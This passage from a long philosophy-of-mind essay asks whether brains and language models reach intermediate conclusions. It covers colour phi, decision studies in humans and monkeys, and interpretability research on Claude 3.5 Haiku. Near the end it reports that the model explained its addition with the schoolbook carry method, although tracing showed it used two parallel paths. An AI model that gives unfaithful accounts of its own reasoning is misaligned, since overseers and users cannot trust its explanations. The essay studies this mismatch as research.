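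Akins also concludes that no evidence could decide between the two histories, that representing a perceptual event is the same as judging that it happened, and that in conscious experience how things seem is no different from how they are.

The gap is clearest for timing. If each content arises at a definite time, and experience consists of contents, then experience should have a definite time too. Scotti draws on Akins for two ideas that help fill the gap. The first is that a brain state must carry the content of an experience but need not share the experience's other properties, such as the order in which events seem to occur. The second is that the visual system consists of specialized modules that work in parallel and exchange results in both directions. Each module finishes its own task at a definite time, but no further process makes the combined result conscious, so there is no further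 finishing time to discover.

The second idea explains why a search for one last stage might fail. It doesn't show that experience has no definite time, because a module's result might be conscious as soon as the module produces it.

### A defence of Cartesian materialism

O'Brien and Opie take up this possibility in *A Defence of Cartesian Materialism* (1999). Cartesian materialism is Dennett's name for the idea that experience begins when information arrives at a particular place in the brain. O'Brien and Opie defend a weaker version, on which information becomes conscious when the brain encodes it in a special medium. The medium need not be in one place, and on their theory it consists of stable patterns of activity all over the cortex.

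They think the argument about colour phi depends on an assumption they call the dissociation thesis, that the brain can represent something explicitly without the person experiencing it. They reject this thesis in their own theory. Dennett grants that the brain's contents arise at definite times, so if every explicit content is conscious, experiences have definite times too.

On this account, the two histories are different events in the brain. If the brain revises memory, the visual cortex settles three times, first on a still red spot, then on a still green spot, and finally on a red spot that moves and turns green. The last pattern then interferes with the storage of the earlier information. If the brain revises its information before the experience of a second still spot can occur, the cortex settles only twice. The networks that have settled on the red spot interfere with those still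 processing the green one, which then settle directly on the moving spot. An experimenter could tell which history is right by looking for a stable pattern that represents a still green spot a little to the right.

In this version of early revision, the person does experience the still red spot. Dennett and Kinsbourne objected to a similar proposal. They argued that if the red spot became conscious at once, the person would notice a gap of about 200 milliseconds before the rest arrived. O'Brien and Opie could answer with the example of the dated letters. The later pattern can represent movement that began earlier, so a delay in the brain need not produce an experience of delay.

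Their test would be difficult to carry out because the result can depend on how long a pattern must last to count as stable. An experimenter could record the pattern that a green spot produces on its own and look for it during colour phi. Suppose the activity stays close to that pattern for 20 milliseconds. If the threshold for stability is 10 milliseconds, the person experienced a still green spot and forgot it, but if it is 30 milliseconds, they never experienced one. Without a reason to prefer one threshold, the choice between the histories is again arbitrary. The theory does give a definite answer when the pattern never occurs or lasts much longer than any plausible threshold, provided that stable activity is what makes a content conscious.

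Roelofs considers a more extreme way to avoid drawing a line between conscious and unconscious drafts: treat them all as conscious, even those the person cannot report. This combines Dennett's model with panpsychism, the view that consciousness is a basic and widespread feature of nature. If the brain produced a draft with two still spots, that draft would be conscious even though the person denies having seen it. Dennett thinks it unreasonable to suppose there is consciousness nobody can access. Even if Roelofs's proposal is right, we would still have to find out whether the brain produced such a draft.

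### Whether the visual system ever concluded "two still spots"

Scotti notes that both histories treat perception as a serial process. In his summary of Akins, the brain registers the two spots and then makes a series of propositional inferences, finally concluding that one spot moved and changed colour. Both histories contain the same inferences and differ only in which results are conscious.

Both histories seem to assume that at some moment the visual system had concluded "two still spots". A system that satisfies constraints in parallel need not have such a moment, so there may be no real difference between the histories. This argument doesn't depend on what anyone could detect.

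The account on which memory is revised clearly makes the assumption, since it says that the person experienced two still spots. The account on which revision comes before experience can do without it. This second account requires the visual system to register red on the left and then green on the right, but both contents are also true of one spot that moved. To conclude that the spots were still, the system would also have to represent that nothing moved between them. In O'Brien and Opie's version of early revision, the system never represents a still green spot.

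An invented network with two units shows how the disputed moment might not occur. One unit stands for "one moving spot" and the other for "two still spots". Once the system has registered both flashes, the moving unit receives a constant input of 0.35, because the interval between them was short, and the still unit receives 0.2. A weight of −0.6 connects the units, which take turns updating by the cube network's rule. The two runs differ only in which unit updates first.

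| Updates so far | Moving unit first: moving | Moving unit first: still | Still unit first: moving | Still unit first: still |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.35 | 0 | 0 | 0.20 |
| 2 | 0.35 | 0 | 0.23 | 0.20 |
| 3 | 0.58 | 0 | 0.23 | 0.25 |
| 4 | 0.58 | 0 | 0.38 | 0.25 |
| 5 | 0.73 | 0 | 0.38 | 0.24 |
| 6 | 0.73 | 0 | 0.51 | 0.24 |

Both runs approach a state with the moving unit at 1 and the still unit at 0. When the moving unit is updated first, the still unit never comes on, so the network has no earlier conclusion to revise. When the still unit is updated first, it is the stronger of the two after the first and third updates. A mechanism that picked the stronger unit after three updates would get "two still spots", while one that waited for a unit to pass 0.5 would get "one moving spot". Whether the network ever concluded that the spots were still depends on which mechanism uses its state.

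Parallel settling therefore permits there to be no moment at which the brain represents two still spots, but doesn't guarantee it. If there is no such moment, the choice between memory revision and early revision is not empty. The memory-revision account is false, because on that account people experienced two still spots, while early revision could still be true. The argument makes the choice empty only in borderline cases like the second run. To extend the result to every case, Dennett and Kinsbourne still need their claim that nothing in the brain marks the start of experience.

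### Contents that belong only to a part

Parts of the visual system might also have definite contents before the whole system reaches any conclusion. Dennett and Kinsbourne estimate that when someone sees a dog and says "dog", carrying out the intention to speak takes about 100 milliseconds. The content "dog" must therefore have reached roughly the brain's language areas at least about 100 milliseconds before the person spoke, whatever the rest of the brain was doing.

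Masking, in which people often report seeing only the second of two stimuli when it closely follows a brief first one, provides another example. Norman, Akins and colleagues (2014; abstract in Simon Fraser University's *Recent Articles & Abstracts*) displayed an unseen patch and then a visible one under different lighting. The unseen patch influenced responses to the visible one when their surface colours matched, but not when the light they reflected matched. The visual system had apparently corrected for the lighting and computed the surface colour of a patch that people did not report seeing. Dennett and Kinsbourne say of masking in general that people may never have experienced the first stimulus, or may have experienced it and immediately forgotten it. On either account, the surface colour was a definite content with its own effects.

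In colour phi, "green on the right" is a good candidate for an intermediate conclusion of this local kind, because the brain has to register the green spot before it can represent a change to green. The touch illusion provides some evidence of a similar dependence, since the earlier taps no longer seem to travel when the later ones are left out. But leaving out the later taps removes the stimulus as well as any content it produces, so the comparison does not isolate the effect of the content. Representing a regular movement up the arm may also in turn alter where the later taps seem to fall. As with the circuit network, only an intervention on the content itself could show whether it served as a premise.

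### Percepts at discrete times

Michael Herzog and his colleagues propose that the brain processes a stimulus unconsciously for up to several hundred milliseconds, with fine resolution in time, and that the resulting percept then becomes conscious all at once. The percept represents durations and sequences much as a written date does in a letter, so it need not unfold over the same period as the events. This theory favours revision before experience, since it implies that the moving spot in colour phi is the first thing people experience.

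Part of the evidence comes from brief stimuli that people combine involuntarily. For example, when a red disc and then a green disc appear in the same place for a few hundredths of a second each, people report seeing one yellow disc rather than a red one followed by a green one.

In 2019 Leila Drissi-Daoudi, Adrien Doerig and Herzog tested whether such combination happens within discrete time windows. They showed lines in quick succession, which people saw as two streams spreading outwards. If one line had a small sideways offset, the other lines in its stream looked offset too. When more than one line had an offset, people could report only the combined result, and this combination continued for up to 450 milliseconds, depending on the person. Offsets that occurred close together did not combine if they fell in different windows. If the brain lost information gradually, the time between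 the offsets should have mattered more than which window they fell in.

The touch illusion may not fit within such a window. At the slowest rhythm that Dennett and Kinsbourne mention, the first tap at the elbow comes 800 milliseconds after the first wrist tap that is felt further up the arm. If the illusion occurs in full at that rhythm, either touch has longer windows than vision or the brain sometimes revises what a person has already experienced.

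The line experiment also measures when offsets stop combining, but experience may begin at a different time. A defender of memory revision can say that people briefly experienced each offset and then forgot it. But the visual system must have registered the separate offsets, since both affect the combined result. Opposite offsets can largely cancel, leaving the line looking almost straight, so the final percept may contain neither of the contents that produced it.

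## Human and monkey decisions measured before they are complete

The evidence about colour phi comes from reports people gave after the display had ended. Hand movements and brain recordings provide evidence while a decision is still under way. In *Continuous attraction toward phonological competitors*, Spivey, Grosjean and Knoblich (2005) used computer mouse movements to study how people recognize spoken words.

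Forty-two students saw two pictures in the top corners of a screen and heard the name of the one to click. The pictures' names began with the same sounds in some trials, such as "candle" and "candy", and with different sounds in others, such as "candle" and "jacket". The word began half a second after the pictures appeared and lasted about half a second. Most people had already started moving the mouse upwards by then, so the word took effect while the hand was moving.

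When the names were similar, people clicked the wrong picture in 8.9 per cent of trials, compared with 2.5 per cent when they were different. Even when people clicked the correct picture, the cursor travelled farther if the names were similar, averaging 30.4 centimetres instead of 26.7, and stayed midway between the pictures for longer. Spivey and colleagues divided each movement into 101 equally spaced moments. The cursor was reliably closer to the correct picture from the 43rd moment onwards when the names were different, but only from the 76th when they were similar.

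They concluded that both words were partly active and that each attracted the hand. In his 2007 book *The Continuity of Mind*, Spivey concludes more generally that the mind spends much of its time between states that have names. On this view, someone who has heard half of "candle" has not yet settled on either "candle" or "candy".

A smooth average path could also come from a mixture of trials. In some, the hand might go straight to the correct picture, and in others it might head for the wrong one and then turn back. To check this, Spivey and colleagues measured the area between each path and a straight line, and calculated a bimodality coefficient. For large samples it is approximately

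b = (s² + 1) / (k + 3)

where s measures how lopsided the distribution is and k how sharply peaked it is compared with a normal distribution. Values above 0.555 suggest more than one group. The coefficient was 0.38 for similar names and 0.37 for different ones.

This counts against a mixture of direct paths and large detours, but the test would miss a mixture with smaller detours. The average difference between the two conditions was only about a third of a standard deviation. If similar names had no effect in two-thirds of the trials and increased the area by one standard deviation in the rest, the average difference would be the same, and the coefficient would be about 0.34, assuming normally distributed areas in each group.

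### One decision and two overlapping movements

*Trajectories emerging from discrete versus continuous processing models in phonological competitor tasks* (van der Wel, Eder and colleagues, 2009) showed that a listener who identifies the word in a single step could produce the same curves. In their model, the hand first moves straight up and then towards the correct picture. The path curves because the motor system adds the second movement to the first before the first has finished.

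Suppose the second movement carries the hand 10 centimetres sideways at a constant speed over 0.6 seconds. It starts 0.3 seconds into the trial when the names are different and 0.5 seconds in when they are similar, because the word then takes longer to identify. At 0.6 seconds, the hand has moved 5 centimetres sideways if the names are different and 1.7 if they are similar. The hand is therefore closer to the wrong picture when the names are similar, although it was never drawn toward that picture.

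Spivey, Dale and colleagues, in *Do Curved Reaching Movements Emerge From Competing Perceptions?* (2010), replied with a three-picture experiment by Kukona and colleagues. The correct picture, such as a goat, was directly above the starting point, with a ghost on one side and a pickle on the other. In van der Wel's model, both movements would go straight up, but people's paths curved towards the ghost. This refutes the model as it stands, but a revised version could include an occasional early command to move towards the ghost, followed by a correction. Eye-tracking gives this some support, because people often glance briefly at the picture with the similar name.

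Spivey and colleagues prefer a model in which the brain prepares both movements at once and takes a weighted average of them. If the pictures are 10 centimetres to the left and right of centre, with weights of 0.3 and 0.7, the hand aims 4 centimetres to the right of centre. They accept that some decisions look discrete. In another task, people had to click a green square, and in a few trials a different square turned green after they had started moving. In about 90 per cent of those trials, the paths were sharply angled, as if one command had replaced another.

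If the averaging model is right, the motor system uses two partial results at the same time. This is evidence that the parts of the state have contents, "candle" and "candy", each with some strength. It is weaker evidence that the whole state has a content of its own, since the average is a point on the screen where there is no picture. The movement may also affect the decision. Cos, Pezzulo and Cisek (2021), in *Changes of Mind after Movement Onset Depend on the State of the Motor System*, applied mechanical pushes while people reached for a target. As the title indicates, whether people changed their minds depended partly on what the arm was already doing, so the arm's path is not just a record of the decision.

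### Steps and ramps in parietal cortex

Recordings from neurons avoid some of these difficulties. In a standard experiment, a monkey watches a cloud of moving dots, judges their overall direction, and reports it by looking at one of two targets. Many neurons in the lateral intraparietal area (LIP), part of the parietal cortex, respond when the monkey is about to look at a particular place. *Neural correlates and neural computations in posterior parietal cortex during perceptual decision-making* describes how a neuron's average firing rate rises before a look towards that place and falls before a look away from it. The rate changes more steeply when the motion is clearer. Researchers usually interpret the firing rate as a running total of the evidence. On that interpretation, a half-finished decision would have graded content.

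Latimer, Yates and colleagues (2015) pointed out in *Single-trial spike trains in parietal cortex reveal discrete steps during decision-making* that sudden steps at different times across trials would produce the same average as a gradual rise. In this invented example, a neuron jumps from 20 to 40 spikes per second once in each of four trials.

| Time | Trial 1 | Trial 2 | Trial 3 | Trial 4 | Average |
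|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 150 ms | 20 | 20 | 20 | 20 | 20 |
| 250 ms | 40 | 20 | 20 | 20 | 25 |
| 350 ms | 40 | 40 | 20 | 20 | 30 |
| 450 ms | 40 | 40 | 40 | 20 | 35 |
| 550 ms | 40 | 40 | 40 | 40 | 40 |

The average firing rate across trials rises steadily through 30, a rate that never occurs in any single trial. The firing rate of a neuron like this would not reflect partial evidence. It would indicate neither choice before the step and one choice after it, so the step would be a natural place to look for a conclusion.

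Latimer and colleagues fit both kinds of model to the spikes from individual trials. The stepping model fit better for about three-quarters of the neurons that distinguished between the choices. Shadlen, Kiani and colleagues (2016) objected in a *Comment* that this result rested on unsupported assumptions about when evidence accumulates, and that stepping explained other data less well. Latimer and colleagues answered in their *Response to Comment* that these points concerned claims they had not made.

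Later work made the contrast less sharp. *Discrete Stepping and Nonlinear Ramping Dynamics Underlie Spiking Responses of LIP Neurons* extended both models. Stepping still fitted more neurons than ramping when the models described spiking more realistically. The paper then made the ramping model more flexible and concluded that both kinds of dynamics play a role.

A single neuron produces too few spikes to reveal much about one decision. Recording from many neurons at once helps, but LIP neurons that respond to the same place are not grouped together, so until recently researchers could rarely record enough of them. *A neural mechanism for terminating decisions* used a denser probe to record 54 to 203 LIP neurons per session, along with neurons in the superior colliculus, which helps control eye movements. Average activity in the two areas was similar, apart from a large burst in the colliculus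 that began about 150 milliseconds before the eye movement. In single trials, LIP activity drifted gradually while the colliculus produced bursts. If the process includes a definite conclusion, a burst is a better candidate for it than any point in the drift.

*Cortical circuit-based lossless neural integrator for perceptual decision-making* notes that activity across a population can ramp even when individual neurons step. If 100 neurons each step at a different time during the same trial, the number that have stepped rises gradually, so the global state passes through intermediate values even though no single neuron does.

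In 2025 Genkin and colleagues published a related analysis of the premotor cortex, which helps prepare movements. Musacchio (2025), in *Shared dynamics, diverse responses*, explains their model, which describes each decision by a single number x that changes according to

dx/dt = −D dΦ(x)/dx + noise

The variable x tends to move downhill on a landscape given by the function Φ, and D scales the movement. This resembles a network settling towards lower energy, with random disturbances. Each neuron has its own curve relating its firing rate to x, so neurons that respond very differently can still reflect the same decision. The model assumes that every trial has such a variable. A good fit supports this assumption, but it doesn't show that other brain areas use x or that the value of x expresses a proposition.

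Even a clear ramp may not represent a judgement about the dots. *Sequential sensory and decision processing in posterior parietal cortex* argues that much of the ramping before an eye movement probably reflects preparation for the movement. The content of that ramping would then be closer to the instruction "look left", which is neither true nor false, than to the judgement "the dots are moving left".

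In *Behavioral demands organize a decision process into distinct yet coordinated neural representations*, Zylberberg and Shadlen (2026) separated the end of a decision from the report of its result. Their monkeys looked at a neutral target when they had finished deciding, and only later at one of two other targets to indicate the direction of motion. The preprint describes distinct but coordinated representations in LIP under these conditions. This suggests that how the brain represents a decision depends partly on what the animal has to do with it, as one would expect on the readout view.

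### What a two-way decoder can miss

Many studies of unfinished decisions rely on a decoder, a program that learns which patterns of activity go with which answers. A simple decoder multiplies each neuron's firing rate by a weight and adds the results to get a decision variable, or DV. It then converts this into a probability:

P(left) = 1 / (1 + e^(−DV))

Suppose a decoder for "left" and "right" uses two neurons, with a weight of 0.1 for the first and −0.1 for the second.

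| State | First neuron (spikes per second) | Second neuron (spikes per second) | DV | P(left) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Typical of "left" | 30 | 10 | 2 | 0.88 |
| Typical of "right" | 10 | 30 | −2 | 0.12 |
| Halfway between them | 20 | 20 | 0 | 0.50 |
| Silent | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0.50 |
| Typical of "up" | 50 | 5 | 4.5 | 0.99 |

The decoder gives the same output for a balanced state and for silence. It is also more confident of "left" when the state is typical of "up" than when it is typical of "left", because "up" was not among the answers it learned. If the decoder has to name one answer, it will name "left" or "right" whatever the state is, so small fluctuations around the halfway point would make its output alternate between the two, even though the state never matched the pattern typical of either.

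Wallis (2018), in *Decoding Cognitive Processes from Neural Ensembles*, explains that training a decoder requires cases in which the correct answer is known. The answer is easy to establish for a picture on a screen but hard to establish for a hidden stage of deliberation, so researchers train decoders on clear cases and apply them to unclear ones. The same extrapolation causes trouble for interpretation maps based on settled states.

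Some decoders use patterns of activity that never occurred in any one brain. *Multiregional representations of intertemporal decision making in human single neurons* reports decoding people's choices with 78 per cent accuracy from the orbitofrontal cortex, an area behind the forehead involved in judging value, and with 73 to 74 per cent accuracy from the amygdala and hippocampus. The decoders combined neurons from different participants and averaged each neuron's activity over the half second in which it best predicted the choice. The result shows that these areas contain information about choices, but it does not show the state of any one brain.

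### Alternating between two rewards

In *Decoding subjective decisions from orbitofrontal cortex*, Rich and Wallis (2016) taught two monkeys which type and amount of reward each of several pictures predicted. They recorded from about 10 to 20 orbitofrontal neurons at a time and trained a decoder to identify a picture's value from the neurons' activity. When a monkey then had to choose between two pictures, the decoder's output often switched back and forth between the two pictures' values, sometimes with near certainty.

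The switching was more frequent when the monkey chose the less valuable option, and choices were faster when activity represented the chosen option more strongly. Periods representing the chosen option were also longer and more frequent. Random errors in the decoder would not explain these patterns, so the switching probably reflects something in the monkey's deliberation.

The alternation in orbitofrontal activity looks more like considering first one option and then the other than like a series of conclusions about what to choose. A sampling network visits alternative interpretations in much the same way. Each state seems to represent what one option is worth, and another part of the brain apparently turns these values into a choice. Wallis reports no evidence that orbitofrontal activity had to be in a particular state when the monkey responded. The monkey does not use the value of the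 first option as a premise for inferring the value of the second, though a later comparison might use both.

Wallis suggests that each value corresponds to an attractor and that the two attractors compete. A network that has settled into an attractor should stay there unless something releases it. Wallis proposes that the theta oscillation, a brain rhythm, periodically weakens the current state and lets the network settle again. Deliberation would then be a rapid series of settlings, each with its own content.

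The brain might also compare the options in parallel. In the preprint *The Laminar Organization of a Decision Circuit in Orbitofrontal Cortex*, Livi, Zhang and colleagues (2026) describe evidence from mice that different groups of orbitofrontal cells help compute and compare values, and that a winner emerges in one layer of the cortex. They test whether this account depends on assuming that each neuron encodes a single variable, and conclude that it does not. If both values are represented throughout a choice, a decoder that allows only one answer at a time could make competition look like alternation. A decoder with a separate output for each option could help distinguish the two.

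Other decoding studies have found periods with no clear choice. *Vacillation, indecision and hesitation in moment-by-moment decoding of monkey motor cortex* trained a decoder on trials with only one available target and applied it to free choices between two. Neural activity usually indicated a quick, steady choice, but sometimes it switched from one choice to the other, and sometimes a clear plan was slow to form. The monkeys' behaviour was also hesitant at these moments, which makes it more likely that they reflect a real lack of commitment rather than a weakness of the decoder.

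### Stopping a decision at a chosen moment

A prediction of an animal's choice is more convincing when an experimenter can interrupt the decision and find out what the animal would choose at that moment. Peixoto, Verhein and colleagues (2021), in *Decoding and perturbing decision states in real time*, did this with two monkeys judging the direction of moving dots. They recorded from motor and premotor cortex and calculated a decision variable (DV) every 10 milliseconds from the preceding 50 to 100 milliseconds of activity. When the DV reached a preset value, the computer removed the dots, and the monkey immediately reported its choice by reaching for a target.

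A DV of 3 should predict about 95 per cent of choices correctly, and a DV of 1 about 73 per cent. Over 5,876 trials, the monkeys' choices came close to these predictions, with average errors of 1.7 and 1.9 percentage points. The stimulus alone predicted about 73 per cent of choices. Adding the average DV for that type of stimulus and moment improved the predictions by only 2 to 3 per cent, while adding the DV from the individual trial improved them by more than 10 per cent. The momentary fluctuations therefore contained information about the decision that averaging had removed.

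In a second experiment, the computer removed the dots when the DV had clearly changed sign, which suggested a change of mind. The researchers detected 2,712 of these changes. They were more common when the motion was weak and early in a trial, and they usually corrected an error, as earlier behavioural studies had found. The decoder was trained only on choices at the end of trials, so its training did not build in these patterns.

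In *Stable choice coding in rat frontal orienting fields across model-predicted changes of mind*, Boyd-Meredith, Piet and colleagues (2022) fitted a model of decision-making to rats' behaviour alone and used it to predict when the animals would change their minds. These predictions accounted for reversals in the firing of neurons in the frontal cortex. This is stronger evidence than a decoder's output, because the timing was predicted without using the neural recordings.

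Peixoto and colleagues also tested whether the decoded state affected how the monkeys used new evidence. When the DV reached a chosen level, they added a small amount of leftward or rightward motion for 200 milliseconds. This motion had less effect on both the DV and the choice when the DV was high. In this sense, a high DV was associated with commitment. The motion also had less effect when it was added later in the trial, even after the researchers allowed for the level of the DV.

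This comes closer to showing that a state functions as a conclusion, since a conclusion should affect what happens next. But Peixoto and colleagues call the DV "only a proxy" for the decision state, because they sampled relatively few neurons in a small part of the brain. In one monkey, the decoder's predictions were off by an average of 9.3 percentage points after apparent changes of mind, compared with 1.7 in other trials. The choice therefore depended on something about how the decision had developed that the current DV did not capture.

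The added motion could affect the monkey's decision only through the visual system, so changing the neural activity itself is a more direct test. Neuroscience News' *New Insight Into How Brain Neurons Influence Choices* reports that Ballesta and colleagues concluded that the values encoded in the orbitofrontal cortex are causally related to monkeys' choices. This shows that the brain uses value signals, but not that it uses each momentary state as a separate conclusion. To test that, an experimenter could wait until a decoder indicated "left", shift the activity towards the pattern for "right", and then add new evidence. If the monkey treated that evidence as it does after reaching "right" on its own, the decoded state would function as a conclusion and not just correlate with one.

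## Intermediate conclusions inside language models

Neuroscientists can record only a small sample of a brain's neurons and can rarely change those neurons' activity precisely. A language model runs on a computer, so researchers can read every activation, change any of them and run the same input again. They can therefore replace a supposed intermediate conclusion and see whether later processing follows the replacement, which is the test proposed earlier for the circuit network and the monkeys' decisions.

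### Layers and words

Most current language models are transformers. A transformer divides text into tokens, which are words or parts of words, and keeps a long list of numbers for each one. A stack of layers updates these lists in a fixed order. In each layer, a mechanism called attention brings information from earlier tokens to later ones, and a set of artificial neurons then processes each token's list separately. After the last layer, the model uses the final token's list to score every possible next token. The program picks one, adds it to the text and runs the layers again for the new token.

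Thousands of units in a layer compute at once, but they don't adjust to one another as the units of the room and cube networks do. Each layer acts once on each token, with its own weights, and passes on the result. Processing ends after the last layer, whether or not the activity has stopped changing. *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* (Gurnee et al., 2026) points out that a stack of layers can compute anything that a network with feedback can compute in the same number of steps. A network with feedback is the special case in which every layer has the same weights.

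In a transformer, a change in layer 20 can't affect layer 10 while the model is processing the same token. A result in a middle layer can therefore affect the answer, but not the other way around. In the circuit network, the current and the total resistance could each affect the other. The transformer's one-way influence meets one condition for inference, but it doesn't show that the earlier result has a content or that the answer depends on it.

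The fixed order of layers does not give a language model a definite series of global states. Suppose a model with 30 layers processes a text of ten tokens. The computer could take all ten tokens through the first layer, then all ten through the second, and so on. It could also take the first token through all 30 layers before starting on the second. Apart from rounding errors, both schedules produce the same numbers, because the numbers computed for a token at any layer depend only on lower layers and on the same or earlier tokens. Halfway through, the first schedule has produced ten half-processed tokens and the second has produced five finished ones. Any conclusion attributed to the whole model at that moment would therefore depend on the schedule, even though the computation is the same. For a transformer, the useful question is which results depend on which others, rather than what happens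 at each instant.

### A log of a model's thoughts

In *Propositional Interpretability in Artificial Intelligence*, Chalmers (2025) proposes that researchers explain AI systems in terms of their attitudes to propositions. Researchers need to know more than which concepts are active, because if "kill" and "humans" are both active, the system might represent an instruction to kill humans or an instruction not to. They also need to know the system's attitude to a proposition, because a system that believes a war has started is very different from one whose goal is to start a war.

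Chalmers's main challenge to researchers is to build a "thought logging" program, which would take the computational facts about a system and list its attitudes over time. For a chess program, the log might include the goal of winning, a judgement with credence 0.8 that a certain queen move will win, the goal of making that move, and the move itself. A complete log could be infinitely long, because a system that believes p arguably also believes "p or q" for every q. Chalmers therefore suggests logging only active attitudes, not standing beliefs.

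He also describes a more ambitious version, reason logging, which would link an earlier attitude to a later one whenever the first played a substantial role in forming the second. Only a log with such links would record intermediate conclusions.

A thought logger needs a theory of what gives a state its content. According to Chalmers, most theories appeal to information, use, or both. On an information-based theory, a state represents cats if it reliably occurs when cats are present under the relevant conditions, such as those in training. On a use-based theory, it represents cats if it leads the system to act in ways directed at cats. He thinks information works well for perception and use works better for abstract concepts such as addition, though use alone is often compatible with several interpretations.

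If the content of a pattern in layer 20 depends partly on what later layers would do with it, nobody can determine that content by examining layer 20 alone. The content can still be definite, because the later layers' weights are fixed before the run begins. But this dependence would conflict with O'Brien and Opie's view that a pattern's content belongs to the pattern itself.

Some philosophers deny that AI systems have minds and therefore that they have beliefs. Chalmers avoids this objection by appealing to generalized propositional attitudes, which do not require a mind. In this sense, even a thermostat represents that the temperature is 60 degrees and has the goal that it be 70. This broader notion makes it easier to accept that a language model has contents partway through its processing, but it also makes the claim less significant, because nobody thinks a thermostat reasons its way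 to its contents.

Chalmers reviews four current methods.

| Method | How it works | What it can find | Main gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Causal tracing | Corrupt part of the input, then restore some of the original activity | Where "The Eiffel Tower is in Paris" affects the answer | Handles one chosen fact at a time |
| Probing | Train a decoder on cases with known answers | "There is a black tile on e4" in the board game Othello | Needs known answers and does not obviously extend to goals |
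| Sparse auto-encoders | Re-encode activity using a few out of millions of units | Concepts such as the Golden Gate Bridge | Finds mostly concepts, not propositions |
| Chain of thought | Read the steps the model writes out | Whole propositions in ordinary language | Written steps may not match internal ones |

Probing, like the decoders used on monkeys, can find information that the system does not use. The Othello example is stronger because the researchers also intervened. When they changed the activity from the pattern for a black tile to the pattern for a white one, the model's moves better suited a board with a white tile there.

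Other results show how far the methods are from a general log. Researchers can edit a model so that it places the Eiffel Tower in Rome, and its output then includes advice to fly to Rome to see the tower. But when the prompt is about a tower in Rome, the edited model's output does not mention the Eiffel Tower, so it is doubtful that the edit installed the whole proposition. A method that Feng and colleagues described in 2024 is better at combining concepts. It finds names and countries separately, then checks which of them the model has bound together. It can recover propositions such as "Greg lives in Italy", but only of kinds that the researchers chose in advance. Chalmers expects partial progress but thinks the whole project will take decades.

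### The state containing Dallas

Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025), in *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, looked for intermediate steps in Claude 3.5 Haiku, a small commercial model made by their employer, Anthropic. They asked it to complete a sentence about the capital of the state containing Dallas, and it answered "Austin". A person might work out that Dallas is in Texas and then recall its capital. The model could have done the same, or it could have learned a direct association between Dallas, capitals and Austin.

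The researchers built a substitute model in which 30 million "features" replace the original's neurons. A feature is a pattern that is often active for one recognizable thing, such as text about Texas. They traced how the features affected one another for this sentence and grouped related ones by hand. In the resulting diagram, the features for Dallas activate those for Texas, which then combine with features for naming a capital to favour "Austin". The diagram also contains a direct route from Dallas to Austin.

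The substitute reproduces the original imperfectly, so the diagram is only a hypothesis about Claude. The researchers tested it by changing activity in Claude itself. Suppressing the Dallas features weakened the Texas features but hardly affected those for naming a capital, and the model named other state capitals. When the researchers suppressed the features for naming a capital, the model completed the sentence with something other than a capital.

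In the most important test, the researchers ran a similar sentence about Oakland to find the features for California. They then ran the Dallas sentence again, suppressing the Texas features and activating the California ones. The model answered "Sacramento", the capital of California, although the sentence still mentioned Dallas.

This is good evidence of an intermediate conclusion. "Texas" appears in neither the question nor the answer. The model derives it from "Dallas" and uses it to find the capital. Changing it also changes the answer in the way we would expect from its content. The circuit network's published results include no such test.

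The swap is still evidence for the Texas step, even though the model also has a direct route to the answer. Suppose, to use invented numbers, that the Texas features add 3 to the score for "Austin" and the direct route adds 1. After the swap, "Sacramento" gets 3 and "Austin" keeps 1, so the answer changes. If the direct route added 4, the model would still answer "Austin" after the swap, even though the Texas step was working as before. A successful swap therefore shows that the step can decide the answer, but the step may be present even when a swap fails. Inspector Clouseau might likewise have drawn his conclusion from two beliefs at once, but in the model researchers can estimate how much each route contributes.

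The intermediate conclusion is less clearly a proposition. The Texas features are also active in other texts about Texas, so by themselves they supply a concept, not the claim that Dallas is in Texas. The best case for a proposition is that, in this sentence, the later layers produce the capital of whichever state's features are active, so the features, together with that use, express something like "the state in question is Texas".

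The interventions also often pushed features to a negative multiple of their normal activity, which may produce effects that do not occur in ordinary runs. The researchers chose their published examples from the successes and say their diagrams give satisfying insight for about a quarter of the prompts they tried. The Dallas result shows that a transformer can reach an intermediate conclusion within a single pass through its layers, but not how often it does so.

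### Thirty-six plus fifty-nine

The same model answers "95" when asked to add 36 and 59. Lindsey and colleagues found that it uses two paths together. One estimates the size of the answer, going from "add something near 57" through "add something near 36 to something near 60" to "the sum is near 92". The other works out the last digit, with features for a number ending in 6 and a number ending in 9 activating a feature for a sum ending in 5. People who learned addition at school would usually add 6 and 9 to get 15, write down the 5, carry the 1, and add 3, 5 and 1.

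Together the two results favour 95, because it is the number ending in 5 that is closest to 92, but neither result is enough by itself.

The processing here follows two branches that meet at the end, not a single series of conclusions. Neither "near 92" nor "ends in 5" is a premise for the other, so a log could list either one first and be equally accurate. Order matters only within each branch, where some steps depend on earlier ones. The Dallas example also has a parallel branch, for naming a capital. It looks like a series only because the step from Dallas to Texas must come before the step from Texas to Austin.

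The proposition that the sum is a number near 92 ending in 5 combines the two results, and it reasonably describes the information available just before the paths meet. But the model can compute the answer without first representing this conjunction as a single claim, since the final step can add the support from each path. The contents of the two separate results explain the answer without the combined proposition.

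When the researchers asked the model how it got 95, it described the schoolbook method, including the carried 1. They traced the answer in this exchange and found the same features as before. The model had learned to explain addition from texts in which people explain it, but had learned to add by a different process. Chalmers identifies this kind of mismatch as the main weakness of using chain of thought as a thought log. The written explanation here is inaccurate as well as incomplete, because it describes a series of conclusions where the model used two parallel paths.

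The feature for adding numbers that end in 6 and 9 also plays the same role outside arithmetic questions. It was active when the model predicted the year of a citation to volume 36 of the journal *Polymer*. The journal began in 1960, so the year of volume 36 is 1959 + 36, or 1995. When the researchers replaced the feature with one for adding two numbers that end in 9, the prediction changed to 1998. A feature that makes the same contribution in such different texts is a good candidate for having a stable content.

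The same content can also be an answer in one calculation and an intermediate conclusion in another, depending only on how the model uses it. For the expression (4 + 5) × 3, the features for 4 + 5 by default push the model to output "9". Other features, which respond to the form of the expression, indicate that a multiplication is still to come, and the model then uses 9 as a step towards 27. Chalmers wants a log to capture this distinction between content and attitude.

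Some active contents are not conclusions. The researchers gave the model a description of a pregnant woman with high blood pressure and abdominal pain and asked which other symptom to check. Features for pre-eclampsia, a dangerous complication of pregnancy, became active, as did weaker ones for disorders of the bile system. The model suggested asking about visual disturbances, a sign of pre-eclampsia. When the researchers suppressed the pre-eclampsia features, it suggested asking about loss of appetite, which fits a bile disorder. It is more plausible that the model represented both diagnoses as possibilities, one of which had more influence on the answer, than that it believed both. Counting every active feature as a belief would imply that it held two rival diagnoses at once.

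### Thinking in vectors

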